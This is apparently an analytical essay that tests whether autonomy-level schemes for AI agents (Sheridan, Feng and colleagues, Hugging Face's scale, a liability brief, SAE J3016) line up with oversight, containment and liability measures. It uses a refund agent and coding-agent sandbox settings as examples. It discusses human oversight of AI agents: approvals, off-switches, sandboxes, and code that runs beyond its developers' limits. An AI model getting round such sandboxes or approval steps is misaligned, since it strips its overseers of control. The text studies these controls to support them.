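# Do autonomy levels for AI agents track what matters for control?

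## What autonomy levels classify and how to test them

An autonomy level is a position on a scale that ranks machines by how far they operate without a person. Engineers have used such scales since the 1970s. More recently, AI laboratories, standards bodies, lawyers and researchers have drawn them up for AI agents, usually with four to six levels, and many of them want stricter controls at the higher levels. So if a company learns that its new agent is at level 4 rather than level 3, something about how it supervises, restricts or answers for the agent ought to change. We can test each scheme by checking whether anything does change, but the test needs some care because the schemes do not all rank the same thing.

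### What an AI agent is

The term "AI agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which focuses on language models that direct their own processes and tool use. Singapore's government acknowledged the lack of consensus in a January 2026 framework, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026). It listed features that agents usually share: some independent planning and action, over several steps, toward a goal set by a user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a broader definition, which covers any compound software system that includes an AI model and takes actions in an environment.

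An AI agent is a system that uses one or more AI models to pursue a goal by taking actions through tools, not only by producing text. A tool is software that the model can call, for instance to search a database or send a payment.

Suppose an online retailer runs an agent that handles refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the complaint against the refund policy, decides on an amount, pays it through the payment system and replies to the customer. A chatbot that only explained the refund policy would not count as an agent.

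### Four things that a level may refer to

Someone who calls the refund agent "level 3" could have any of four facts in mind.

Capability is what the agent is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it. Permission is what the retailer has authorised it to do, and with whose approval. The agent may be able to settle a dispute over a €4,000 sofa, but it might be allowed to pay refunds only up to €100 alone, and larger ones once a clerk agrees. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, draw on their work at ExxonMobil to compare this with employees, who may have to ask before doing a job they could do unaided.

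Reach is the set of systems, data and tools that the agent can affect. It is easy to confuse with permission, which is what the agent's instructions allow. Suppose the retailer's instructions limit refunds to €100, but the agent's password for the payment system also works for a payment of €10,000. If the agent misreads a message or is manipulated by a fraudster, the retailer could lose far more than €100, because reach determines how much the agent can pay out.

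Another factor is human involvement, which covers who reviews the agent's work, how often, and whether they do so before or after a refund is paid. Autonomy in the strict sense is how far an agent operates without this involvement. Involvement overlaps with permission, but a rule that a clerk must approve every refund does not determine how involved the clerk is, since a clerk who approves four hundred an hour is hardly involved.

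Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to run without its user. In their example, an agent that can call only a calculator but works in the background all day with nobody watching has a lot of autonomy and little of what they call agency, which is close to reach. An agent with many tools that stops to consult its user has more agency and less autonomy.

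A single number can hide such differences. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, managed files and ran shell commands, which are typed instructions that can change nearly anything on a computer. Yet they appeared to be at level 2 on the scale from 0 to 5 that Mirsky proposed in 2025. Level 3 requires an agent to recognise when a task exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 therefore depends on a capability, and an agent could gain or lose access to every file on the machine without crossing it.

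Other papers use "autonomy" in different ways. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* separates self-sufficiency, the ability to perform a task without help, from self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. Self-sufficiency is a form of capability. The refund agent has almost no self-directedness, even if a clerk rarely checks on it, because the retailer sets its goal. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four linked dimensions for clinical robots instead of a single label: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the workflow runs without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable.

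### Sheridan and Verplank's scale

The practice of grading automation in numbered steps goes back to a technical report on underwater machines, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). It reviewed how people remotely controlled vehicles, mechanical arms and sensors for jobs such as searching under water and recovering objects. Much of the interest was in supervisory control, in which a person gives a machine orders and checks on it from time to time, while the machine does short stretches of the work by itself.

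The scale has ten levels and describes how a person and a computer could divide a task. At the lowest level, the computer does only what the operator requires. Further up, it offers options for the operator to choose from, and at the top it makes all the decisions.

Decades later, Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, restated the scale in nine steps for pilots and air traffic controllers. The same steps can describe a clerk issuing refunds. At step 1 the clerk does everything without the computer's help. The computer suggests many possible refunds at step 2, ranks them at step 3, and recommends one at step 4. At step 5 it pays the recommended refund if the clerk approves. At step 6 the clerk has a limited time to veto the payment before it goes through automatically. From step 7 on, the computer chooses the refund and pays it. It must inform the clerk at step 7, informs the clerk only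 on request at step 8, and ignores the clerk at step 9.

Sheridan argued that keeping a person "in the loop" is a matter of degree, and that the real debate is about which level to use. The decision aids then reaching air traffic controllers fell between steps 2 and 5. The scale doesn't cover how serious an error's consequences are or who bears them. Later authors have questioned even its original use. Shneiderman (2020) puts automation and human control on two separate scales, and Sheridan himself came to doubt that anyone can make a science of dividing work between people and machines. His comment appears in EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

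### Oversight, containment and liability

For a level to matter to control, it has to affect a measure that somebody can take. Such measures come in three kinds.

An oversight measure lets people watch, approve, correct or stop an agent. The retailer could require a clerk's approval for every refund above €100. It could also log the agent's actions in a record that nobody can alter, as Zheng and colleagues do for an agent that repairs gaps in drilling data.

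A containment measure limits what the agent can affect whether or not anyone is watching. One example is a daily payment limit of €2,000 enforced inside the payment system. The same ExxonMobil agent uses another measure, passing the requester's identity to each tool so that the tool can refuse actions that person isn't authorized to take.

A liability rule determines who is legally responsible for harm. Under product liability law, a manufacturer can have to pay for damage from a defective product even if nobody was careless. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. One of the legal articles that Raji and Bashir review, by Lior (2020), considers that rule as an analogy for AI. The retailer cannot put liability in place itself, as it can the other two kinds, because courts and legislatures decide it. But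 the prospect of paying may well affect how many approval steps and spending caps the retailer uses.

The measures an agent needs depend partly on reversibility, meaning whether and how easily anyone can undo what it did. The retailer can cancel store credit with a few clicks but may be unable to recover money sent to a stranger's bank account. Zheng and colleagues draw a starker contrast between a coding agent that saves changes to a version-controlled repository, which keeps earlier versions, and an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process.

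### The two-part test

L(*a*) is the level of an agent *a*, and M(*a*) is the set of measures it needs. The test has two parts.

A boundary between two adjacent levels is decision-relevant if crossing it, with all other facts fixed, changes at least one measure. This requires a realistic pair of agents, *a* just below the boundary and *b* just above it, that differ only in what the boundary marks and for which M(*a*) ≠ M(*b*).

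A scheme is sufficient if any two agents at the same level need the same measures, that is, if L(*a*) = L(*b*) implies M(*a*) = M(*b*). Someone who knows only an agent's level can then look up which measures it needs. The scheme has a gap wherever two agents share a level but need different measures.

The condition about other facts is easy to neglect. Agents at higher levels may also have stronger models, more tools and more money to spend. A retailer that guards its level 4 agents more closely than its level 3 agents may be responding to the money, in which case the level is only a rough proxy for it. A boundary also needs only one realistic pair to pass, so it can count as decision-relevant and still make no difference to most agents.

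A scheme can pass one half of the test and fail the other, as two invented schemes for classifying four refund agents illustrate. Scheme X has two levels, one for agents that suggest refunds and one for agents that pay them. Scheme Y has four levels because it also distinguishes agents by how many suggestions they make and how the money is sent.

| Agent | What it does | Form of refund | Measures it needs | Level in X | Level in Y |
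|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Suggests several amounts; a clerk pays | Store credit | Activity log | 1 | 1 |
| B | Suggests one amount; a clerk pays | Store credit | Activity log | 1 | 2 |
| C | Pays without approval | Store credit | Activity log, daily review | 2 | 3 |
| D | Pays without approval | Bank transfer | Activity log, daily review, spending cap | 2 | 4 |

The one boundary in scheme X is decision-relevant, because agents B and C differ only in who makes the payment, and that difference adds a daily review. But scheme X is not sufficient, since C and D share level 2 and only D needs a spending cap. Scheme Y is sufficient for these four agents, since no two with different needs share a level. However, its boundary between levels 1 and 2 is not decision-relevant, because A and B have the same needs.

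Either half of the test is easy to pass alone. A scheme with a separate level for every agent is always sufficient, and a scheme with one level has no idle boundaries because it has no boundaries. Passing both halves is harder because adding levels to close gaps can create boundaries that change nothing, and merging levels to remove idle boundaries can open gaps.

Sheridan's nine steps do fairly well on boundaries when applied to the refund agent. Between steps 4 and 5 the computer gains the power to pay, so the retailer has to consider what its password allows. Between steps 5 and 6 a clerk's silence changes from refusal to consent, so somebody has to be on duty to object before the time limit expires. From step 2 to step 4 the computer only narrows down its suggestions, and it is hard to name a control measure that changes at either step. The scale fails on sufficiency because a €20 store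 credit and a €4,000 bank transfer can fall on the same step.

Part of that good result is true by definition. Step 5 is an approval and step 6 is a veto, so moving from one to the other is itself a change in oversight. Any scheme that defines its levels by what a person does will pass the first half of the test this way. Passing becomes informative when another measure also depends on which step applies, such as a staffing rule for the veto period or a lower spending cap.

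### Levels for other purposes

A scheme that fails the test may still be useful for other purposes. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) uses six levels, modelled on the carmakers' scale for driving automation, to clarify the term "data agent" and organize a literature review. Neither purpose requires anyone to base a spending cap on the levels. Zheng and colleagues report that nicknames for their own levels, such as "hands on" and "mind on", are effective for communication. A vendor that advertises a "level 4" refund agent is mostly promising buyers that it will need little attention, and the label may be accurate enough for that rough promise.

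Problems start when people take a level from one of these uses and put it in a rule. Someone who writes a contract requiring human approval "for all agents at level 3 and below" assumes that those agents are alike in the ways that matter for approval. An author who defined the levels only to sort a reading list had no reason to check this.

### Where the measures come from

The test requires someone to specify M(*a*), and some authors name the measures themselves. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which run from a user who operates the agent to a user who only observes it, as one input in assigning agents to three risk tiers. The lowest tier calls for documentation, basic human supervision and audit logs. The middle tier calls for measures such as a kill switch and enhanced monitoring, and the highest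 calls for outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators.

Because the measures are written down, anyone can check the boundaries between levels against the rules. Levels 1 and 2 map to the low tier and levels 3 and 4 to the middle one, so moving from 1 to 2 or from 3 to 4 does not by itself change an agent's tier. Level 5 puts an agent in the top tier regardless of anything else. The effect of the boundary between levels 2 and 3 is unclear. Levels 3 and 4 lift an agent into the middle tier only if its scores on a separate twelve-item rubric are borderline between low and medium. But an agent counts as low risk only if it has the lowest score on every item, and a single higher score already moves it up, which leaves no obvious room for a borderline case. The rubric also scores human supervision separately, on three points, so a change in supervision can shift an agent's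 tier even when the change of level does not.

The level is not sufficient either, and Liu and colleagues do not treat it as sufficient. In their illustrative examples, a knowledge assistant and a decision support system are both at levels 1 to 2, but the assistant is in the middle tier and the decision support system is in the top tier because it may draw on regulated data, such as patient records. The refund agent would be what they call a transaction agent, typically at level 3 and in the middle tier. That placement depends on giving transaction agents the lowest score for action authority, which is odd because the rubric reserves the highest score for full authority to execute transactions. As the rubric is worded, a refund agent that pays refunds on its own seems to belong in the top tier, while remaining at level 3.

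Feng and colleagues, who proposed these levels, leave the choice of control measures to others. They sketch how an agent might behave at each level and what control its user would have, and call these sketches descriptive rather than prescriptive. Testing such a scheme therefore requires taking measures from a statute, a technical standard or a company's own rules. Two people who disagree about which measures a refund agent needs can then disagree about whether the same boundary between levels matters, so a finding that a boundary changes nothing holds only for a stated list of measures.

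## The view that levels should describe how far the user stays in charge

Several later works build on the five levels of Feng and colleagues. Liu and colleagues attached risk tiers to them, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, uses them to rate products. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt them for public offices and other regulated settings. The idea behind the levels is that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that a better model does not automatically mean a more autonomous agent.

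### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues make their case by describing one agent in five versions. All five use the same model, tools and computer, and can operate a graphical interface, browse the web, run code and write documents. In each version, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The versions differ in how much of the work the user does and how the user can intervene.

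If the same parts can make five such different products, an agent's capability does not determine its autonomy. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak agent work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

This matters for control because it lets developers adjust autonomy separately from capability. If autonomy rose with capability, developers could keep people in charge only by holding back better models. Keeping users involved also has benefits unrelated to accidents. For example, someone practising a language learns little from an agent that does all the translating. Feng and colleagues therefore reject the idea that an agent at a higher level is better.

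One objection is that developers do consider capability when they choose how much autonomy to give an agent. Safin and Balta describe a public organisation that used an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the responsible unit. The designers considered having an expert approve every email, but left that step out because the classifier had become accurate enough, and sent only the uncertain cases to an expert. They could still have kept the approval step, so the example is consistent with Feng and colleagues' view that capability influences autonomy but does not determine it.

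### The five roles

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when they click a button and completes lines of code. It acts only when the user invokes it or approves a suggestion, and it avoids decisions that depend on preference, such as which data source to trust. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

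At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user might analyse the data while the agent reads reports. Both can see progress in a shared document. The user's main control is the ability to take over the agent's work and finish it if the agent repeats the same search endlessly or cites papers that do not exist.

At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause the agent, comment on its document and have it redo a step. If they dislike part of the plan, they tell the agent, which writes a new plan. They generally cannot edit the plan or take over, though Feng and colleagues write only that there "may be no mechanism" for takeover.

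At level 4 the user is an *approver*. The agent shows its plan but does not ask for comments. It turns to the user only when it cannot get past an obstacle, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The user can specify beforehand which actions require approval. The difference from level 3 can be small. Before writing a final report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent picks a bullet-point format and asks for a yes or no. A level 4 agent has to recognise consequential actions that nobody has listed, and its user has to keep reading what they approve.

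At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read the agent's activity logs but cannot give it input. The user's only control is an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They suggest exceptions when the material is so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse, or when the agent runs in a closed environment where it cannot affect the outside world.

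This last definition is very strict. An agent that never asks for anything but follows any correction the user types fits neither level 4 nor level 5, because a level 4 agent must sometimes ask for input and a level 5 agent can't accept corrections. Safin and Balta avoid the problem by letting the level 5 user intervene as well as monitor, which is probably closer to how people run unattended agents.

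### Who counts as the user

The levels describe the role of the user, whom Feng and colleagues define as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. In their example, a person puts a medical question to a chatbot, which passes it to a specialist medical agent, so the chatbot is the specialist's user. If the specialist is at level 1, the chatbot is its operator, planning the work and invoking every action. A level 1 agent could therefore run all day under close direction without any person looking at it.

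The definition causes a different problem for the online retailer's refund agent. The customer with the broken kettle starts the request, so the user is the customer, not the clerk who has to approve a €150 refund. If we read the definition literally, the agent would get the same level whether or not the retailer employs the clerk, even though the clerk is the main oversight measure. We could instead treat the retailer as the user, since it set the agent to work, and the level would then reflect the clerk's oversight. But that replaces the person who makes the request with the person who supervises the agent, and these are often different people.

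### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. This body could be a government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company.

The developer gives this body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which argues that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The autonomy case is modeled on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The body runs its own private tests and grants the certificate if the agent passes. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's metadata so that other developers and agents can read it. If the agent fails, the developer revises the agent or the case and tries again.

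A certificate could help evaluators decide what to test. They might test a level 4 or 5 agent mainly on long-term planning, and a level 2 or 3 agent mainly on the component that decides when to ask the user. A certificate could also help developers combine agents. A team of only level 1 agents would just wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

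The certificate is valid only for the agent's stated model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer has to renew it after adding a tool for changing a database or moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The issuer can speed up renewal for minor changes.

This makes the certificate more useful for control than the level alone, because it also records part of the agent's reach. However, the renewal checks only whether the agent still interacts with its user as certified. Suppose the refund agent has a level 4 certificate for issuing store credit, and the retailer adds a tool for bank transfers. If the agent still asks for approval in the same circumstances, it keeps its level 4 certificate. The agent now needs a spending cap, but nothing in the procedure would prompt the issuer to require one.

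### Assisted evaluation

To issue certificates, somebody has to measure autonomy. Benchmarks of capability are not enough for this if autonomy is a separate choice. Reading the agent's code is a cheap first check, but it doesn't show how the agent and its user interact. Feng and colleagues therefore propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a user stands by to help and records what help they give. The user can be a person or another AI agent. The procedure has three steps:

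1. The testers choose a set of tasks and a success threshold, T. They run the agent without any help. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, they run it again with the kind of involvement typical of level 4, such as approving and rejecting actions. If that fails too, the user adds the feedback typical of level 3, and so on down the scale until the agent reaches T.
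3. The testers compare the record of the user's involvement with the descriptions of the levels and assign the one that fits.

An agent at level 1 would need five rounds, so testers can save effort by starting at the level they expect and adjusting the amount of help from there.

The stated aim is to measure how much involvement the agent *requests*. But the procedure finds the least involvement it *needs*. If *s*ₖ(*a*) is the success rate of agent *a* with the involvement typical of level *k*, the result is roughly

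L(*a*) = the highest *k* for which *s*ₖ(*a*) ≥ T.

The formula seems to measure capability, since it contains a success rate and a threshold, T, but no term for the controls that the developer built. If the testers raise T, the same agent can drop from level 5 to level 4. If the developer installs a better model and changes nothing else, the agent can move up.

The level an evaluation assigns can differ widely from the level of the agent's design, as two hypothetical coding agents show. Agent P has a shared plan and a takeover button, like a level 2 agent, but its model is so good that it completes every task unaided, so the evaluation puts it at level 5. Agent Q gives its user only an off-switch, so its design is level 5, but it performs badly and fails the first round. Since Q cannot accept help, the procedure then produces no level unless the testers add some way of helping, in which case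 Q gets a level below 5.

The best reply is that the testers run the whole agent, including its approval steps. An agent that halts until somebody approves its next action cannot finish the first round, however good its model is, so its design does keep it from being rated level 5. This reply works for any control that makes the agent wait, which covers most of level 4 and much of level 1, but not for controls the user can ignore, such as P's takeover button.

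Underrating Q is the more worrying error, because a low rating would make an unreliable agent that nobody can correct look closely supervised. A defender could argue that overrating P is harmless caution, since a certificate only sets an upper limit and P's user could leave it alone all day.

Two measurements could repair the scheme. Testers would first check which controls the agent has and whether it respects them, for instance whether it stops when the user refuses permission. They would then use the assisted evaluation to measure how much help it needs. They might find that Q is designed for level 5 but needs, say, level 2 involvement, which is a good reason not to deploy it. This fits the original thesis better than a single rating does, and the first check could go in the autonomy case, which already has to include proof of how the agent interacts.

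### Levels by who controls the program

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much the model's output determines what the surrounding program does, rather than by the user's role. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes software for using them, and they adapted the idea from the *smolagents documentation*, the guide to one of the company's software libraries.

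The scale has five levels, shown here with different versions of the refund agent. In a *simple processor*, the program only displays the model's output, such as a draft reply to the customer. In a *router*, the output selects one of several paths that the developer wrote. The model decides whether the complaint qualifies, and the program refunds the purchase price or refuses. At the *tool call* level, the model chooses which function to run and with what inputs, so it can set the amount of the refund. A *multi-step agent* also decides what to do next and when to stop. It might check the order, query the courier and then issue the refund. A *fully autonomous agent* writes and runs new code, so it could write its own script to search the payment records.

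People lose some control at each higher level. With a router they still determine how every function works, but with a multi-step agent they determine only which functions exist. At the highest level, Mitchell and colleagues regard the system as in control, and the only measure they propose is that nobody should build it.

They reached this conclusion by collecting industry surveys, case studies, news reports and definitions of agents. They identified fourteen values at stake, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how the risks and benefits for each change across levels. Some risks, such as false statements, come from the underlying model and exist at every level. For efficiency and several other values, more autonomy brings both benefits and risks. But for privacy, safety and security, they found that the risks grow with autonomy.

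The security argument best supports a line at the top level. At levels up to the multi-step agent, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can prevent a breach by, for example, blocking communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code may find a route that no developer anticipated. Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. It took people comparing different warning systems to discover the mistake.

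The false alarm is a good reason to keep people involved in decisions about nuclear war, but it has little to do with whether a program writes code. The rest of the evidence is reasoned judgement, not measured accident rates. Mitchell and colleagues also conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit, although their own appendix lists some, including the complete automation of complex processes. The claim makes more sense as a judgement that the harms outweigh the benefits. To the opposing view that fully autonomous systems could compensate for human error or help solve problems such as climate change, they respond that even an artificial general intelligence, if anyone builds one, should remain under some human control.

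A bigger difficulty is that Mitchell and colleagues define the top level in two ways. Their table of levels requires only that the model "creates & executes new code", while their introduction describes systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Under the first definition, the ban would cover most coding agents and the default agent in Hugging Face's own library, which the company says writes its tool calls in Python. Under the second, a coding agent that cannot get out of a sandbox is permissible. The second reading is more plausible, and their argument about security supports it, since they worry about code that gets past the developers' limits.

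Other opponents of full autonomy define it differently. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels and reserves the highest for AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. A coding agent that writes thousands of lines to fix an assigned bug would not reach that level. People who agree that "fully autonomous" agents should not exist can therefore disagree about whether a particular product is one.

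### One coding agent on both scales

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a convenient test because it separates two settings that both scales tend to blur. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, such as which files it can change and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when it has to ask first. By default, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder, has no network access, and asks before going beyond those limits. Users can turn off approval requests in any sandbox mode.

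The table shows four combinations of these settings. The level 5 ratings use Safin and Balta's looser definition, which lets the user intervene.

| Settings | Level by user's role | Level by program control | Runs code beyond set constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Reads files only, never asks | 5 (observer) | Multi-step agent | No |
| B. Works in the project folder, asks before going further | 4 (approver) | Fully autonomous | No |
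| C. Works in the project folder, never asks | 5 (observer) | Fully autonomous | No |
| D. No sandbox, never asks | 5 (observer) | Fully autonomous | Yes |

A ranks above B on the scale based on the user's role but below B on the scale based on program control, so neither scale can replace the other. B is more dangerous in most respects because, unlike A, it can change files.

Both schemes miss a difference between C and D, which have the same level on each scale. A mistake by C can damage one project, while D can alter anything its user's account can access. OpenAI labels D an elevated risk and does not recommend it unless something other than the sandbox, such as a container, isolates the agent from the rest of the machine.

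Mitchell and colleagues' second definition of full autonomy does separate C from D, but according to whether the constraints are in place, so the boundary is itself a containment measure. Under this definition, the advice not to build fully autonomous agents amounts to advice not to remove the sandbox.

Codex also has a setting that sends approval requests to a second AI agent instead of the user. This reviewer checks for risks such as data theft or destructive actions and refuses anything it rates as a critical risk. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't go ahead. The reviewer isn't the user in Feng and colleagues' sense, because it did not issue the original request. Judged by the user's role, turning this setting on would move B most of the way to level 5, even though the reviewer still checks each approval request.

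These settings also complicate the idea that the developer chooses the level. Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, can press two keys mid-session to change how often it asks for permission. The developer sets a range of levels, and the user picks one. An autonomy certificate records a maximum, so a certificate for Codex would have to put it at level 5, even for the many users who never turn off the approval requests.

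### The boundaries compared

The next table applies the decision-relevance test to all eight boundaries. It lists the measures that the papers name. Where they name none, it lists measures the retailer would plausibly need for the refund agent if only the level changed.

| Boundary | Oversight | Containment | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By user's role** | | | |
| Operator to collaborator (1–2) | Takeover and a shared view of progress replace approval or invocation of each action | Tighter credentials, since the agent now works on tasks alone | None named |
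| Collaborator to consultant (2–3) | Pausing and commenting replace takeover | No change | None named |
| Consultant to approver (3–4) | Approval of listed actions replaces consultation | No change | None named |
| Approver to observer (4–5) | An off-switch replaces approval, and somebody has to watch the logs | A sandbox or fewer tools | None named |
| **By program control** | | | |
| Simple processor to router | A log of the model's choices | A daily cap, if one path pays money | None named |
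| Router to tool call | Review of the inputs chosen | A cap on each payment | None named |
| Tool call to multi-step agent | A way to stop the agent midway | A limit on steps or total spending | None named |
| Multi-step to fully autonomous agent | No specific change | A ban, or a sandbox outside the program | None named |

All four user-role boundaries change oversight by definition, as some of Sheridan's steps do. Between levels 2 and 3, nothing else seems to change. Two coding agents could be identical except that one lets the user edit its plan and the other makes the user ask for an edit. This difference could matter a great deal to users, but both agents would need the same sandbox, credentials and logs. Moving from level 3 to level 4 at least adds the task of deciding which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

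The boundary between levels 4 and 5 does affect containment. Once nobody approves an agent's actions, limits on what it can do have to prevent the harm that an approver might have caught. Feng and colleagues accept this when they name a closed environment as one of the few justifications for level 5. Safin and Balta make it a general rule that an agent should be able to do less when people have less chance to correct its errors, unless it is reliable enough to work alone. In one of their examples, an agent turns the eligibility criteria of public funding programmes into executable rules without a person signing off on each one. The designers run those rules in a sandbox, cut off from external systems.

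That rule rests on reasoning and two worked examples, but it is sensible, and it makes the user-role levels more relevant to containment than they first appear. The levels are still not sufficient. Safin and Balta point out that whether a person has to approve an action is separate from whether anyone can undo it. A level 4 agent that saves drafts and one that submits final legal filings have the same relationship with their users, but the second needs much stronger safeguards. For example, the agent could write to a provisional record that takes effect only when someone confirms it.

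Liu and colleagues face the same limit with coding assistants. Alongside the five levels, they describe four ways of deploying these tools, starting with one that only suggests code. The third can work for more than half an hour and may skip approvals, and they expect it to fall in either the middle or the top risk tier. Access to live, cloud or regulated systems distinguishes the fourth, whatever the user's role, and they expect it to be in the top tier.

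The program-control boundaries are more useful for containment, since each gives the model a new kind of choice that somebody can limit. Once the refund agent can choose the amount, for instance, the retailer has reason to cap it. But this scale doesn't measure how much is at stake either. A router that approves €4,000 refunds for sofas is only at the second of five levels, below a multi-step agent that can only look up delivery dates.

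Neither scheme attaches any liability rule to its levels. Feng and colleagues come closest when they recommend level 1 for work in which a lack of human involvement could have legal consequences, but there the law influences the choice of level. If a refund agent at level 4 sends €4,000 to a fraudster, a clerk may have approved the payment. At level 5, the clerk could only have switched the agent off. A court might well care about that difference, but the levels do not determine whether the clerk, the retailer or the developer should bear the loss.

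## The view that levels should decide who is liable

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes a scale of autonomy to help courts decide who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. Lisa Soder, Julia Smakman, Connor Dunlop and Oliver Sussman wrote the brief for Interface, a European technology policy think tank, in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. Soder, Smakman and colleagues had presented a preliminary version, *Levels of Autonomy* (2024), at a machine learning workshop.

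The brief's main claim is that liability should depend on who controls the agent. A user who decides when an agent acts, and checks what it does, can prevent harm and should be liable for failing to. As the agent takes over those decisions, the developer, who designed how the agent makes them, should bear more of the liability.

### The argument from control

The proposal concerns tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation even from someone they have no contract with. Most claims are for negligence, which requires the claimant to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused harm of a kind a reasonable person would have foreseen.

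Interface argues that agents make each part of such a claim harder to prove. Some of the harm is intangible, such as a lost chance of a job, although agents also cause concrete harm, such as wrong purchases. Many companies may have contributed to the harm, since one trains the model, another writes the software that connects it to tools, and a third sells the product. And if nobody could have predicted what the agent did, it is hard to prove that more care would have prevented it. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) also starts from the problem that developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate what these systems produce.

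Levels are meant mainly to help courts decide whether someone took enough care. A court can fairly blame a clerk for approving a payment when the suspicious account number was on the screen, but not for failing to stop a payment the clerk never saw. Interface wants courts to use the scale as an aid to such judgements and calls the results "rules of thumb", so the proposal is not a formula that decides cases by itself.

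The brief treats everyone who builds the model, the surrounding software or other parts of the agent as "the developer", and would often hold them jointly responsible, so that victims don't have to work out which company made the crucial mistake. Everyone else is "the user". The online retailer fits neither label neatly, but it makes most sense to treat it as the user, since it chose the refund agent's tools and limits.

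### What each level implies

The five levels run from simple to fully autonomous. They adapt the Hugging Face scale of Mitchell and colleagues, but cover more than who controls the program. Each level depends on how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and what access it has to outside systems.

The brief also considers strict liability, under which a defendant has to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. Courts usually reserve it for unusually dangerous activities.

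| Level | Type of agent | Who answers for negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Narrow tasks, with substantial oversight by the user | Mainly the user | Unlikely |
| 3 | Between the two | The user, or increasingly the developer | Unlikely |
| 4 | Broad goals, perhaps with approval steps and restricted access | Increasingly the developer | Depends on how far such checks reduce the risk |
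| 5 | Broad goals and open access, with little human intervention | Mainly the developer | Possible |

The entry for level 3 is ambiguous because the brief has two accounts of who is liable. According to its executive summary, responsibility begins to move to developers at levels 3 and 4. According to the main text, users of agents at levels 1 to 3 are "in charge" and remain liable, and responsibility shifts at level 4.

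The inconsistency also affects which boundary between levels changes who is liable. In the summary's version it is the boundary between levels 2 and 3, and in the other version it is the one between levels 3 and 4. Moving from level 1 to level 2 changes nothing in either version, and moving from level 4 to level 5 mainly strengthens the case against the developer and for strict liability. The five levels therefore produce only about three different legal positions.

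Strict liability fits the levels less well than negligence does. Interface expects agents at levels 1 to 3 to be too limited to count as dangerous, but that expectation is about their reach and tasks rather than how much control their users have. Running a level 5 agent that reorganises a photo collection is hardly an abnormally dangerous activity, while a level 2 agent that suggests settings for a chemical plant may contribute to a disaster. The brief's appendix notes that control plays a less obvious role in strict liability, since a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even after taking every precaution.

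### Six levels of driving automation

Many autonomy scales, including this one, are modelled on J3016, a standard for road vehicles published by the engineering association SAE International. It has six levels. At level 0 a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings. At level 1 the car steers or controls its speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver supervises. A level 3 system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person has to take over when the system signals. A level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over within the conditions it was designed for, and a level 5 system is not limited to particular conditions.

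The biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3. Assembly Magazine's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reports that the 2021 revision named levels 1 and 2 "Driver Support Systems", in contrast to the "Automated Driving Systems" of levels 3 to 5.

J3016 allocates the work of driving, which is a separate matter from who is liable for a crash. SAE International (2021) writes that the document imposes no requirements on driving systems and should be "descriptive and informative rather than normative". People still often credit the standard with settling who is responsible for a crash. *A Survey of Data Agents*, for example, describes it as "explicitly allocating responsibility between human and machine" and helping insurers and regulators to assess liability.

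A legislature could still use a level to define which cars a statute covers, since one of the standard's stated purposes is to answer questions of scope for people drafting laws. But the legislature would have to decide for itself who is liable for those cars.

### The British test for self-driving

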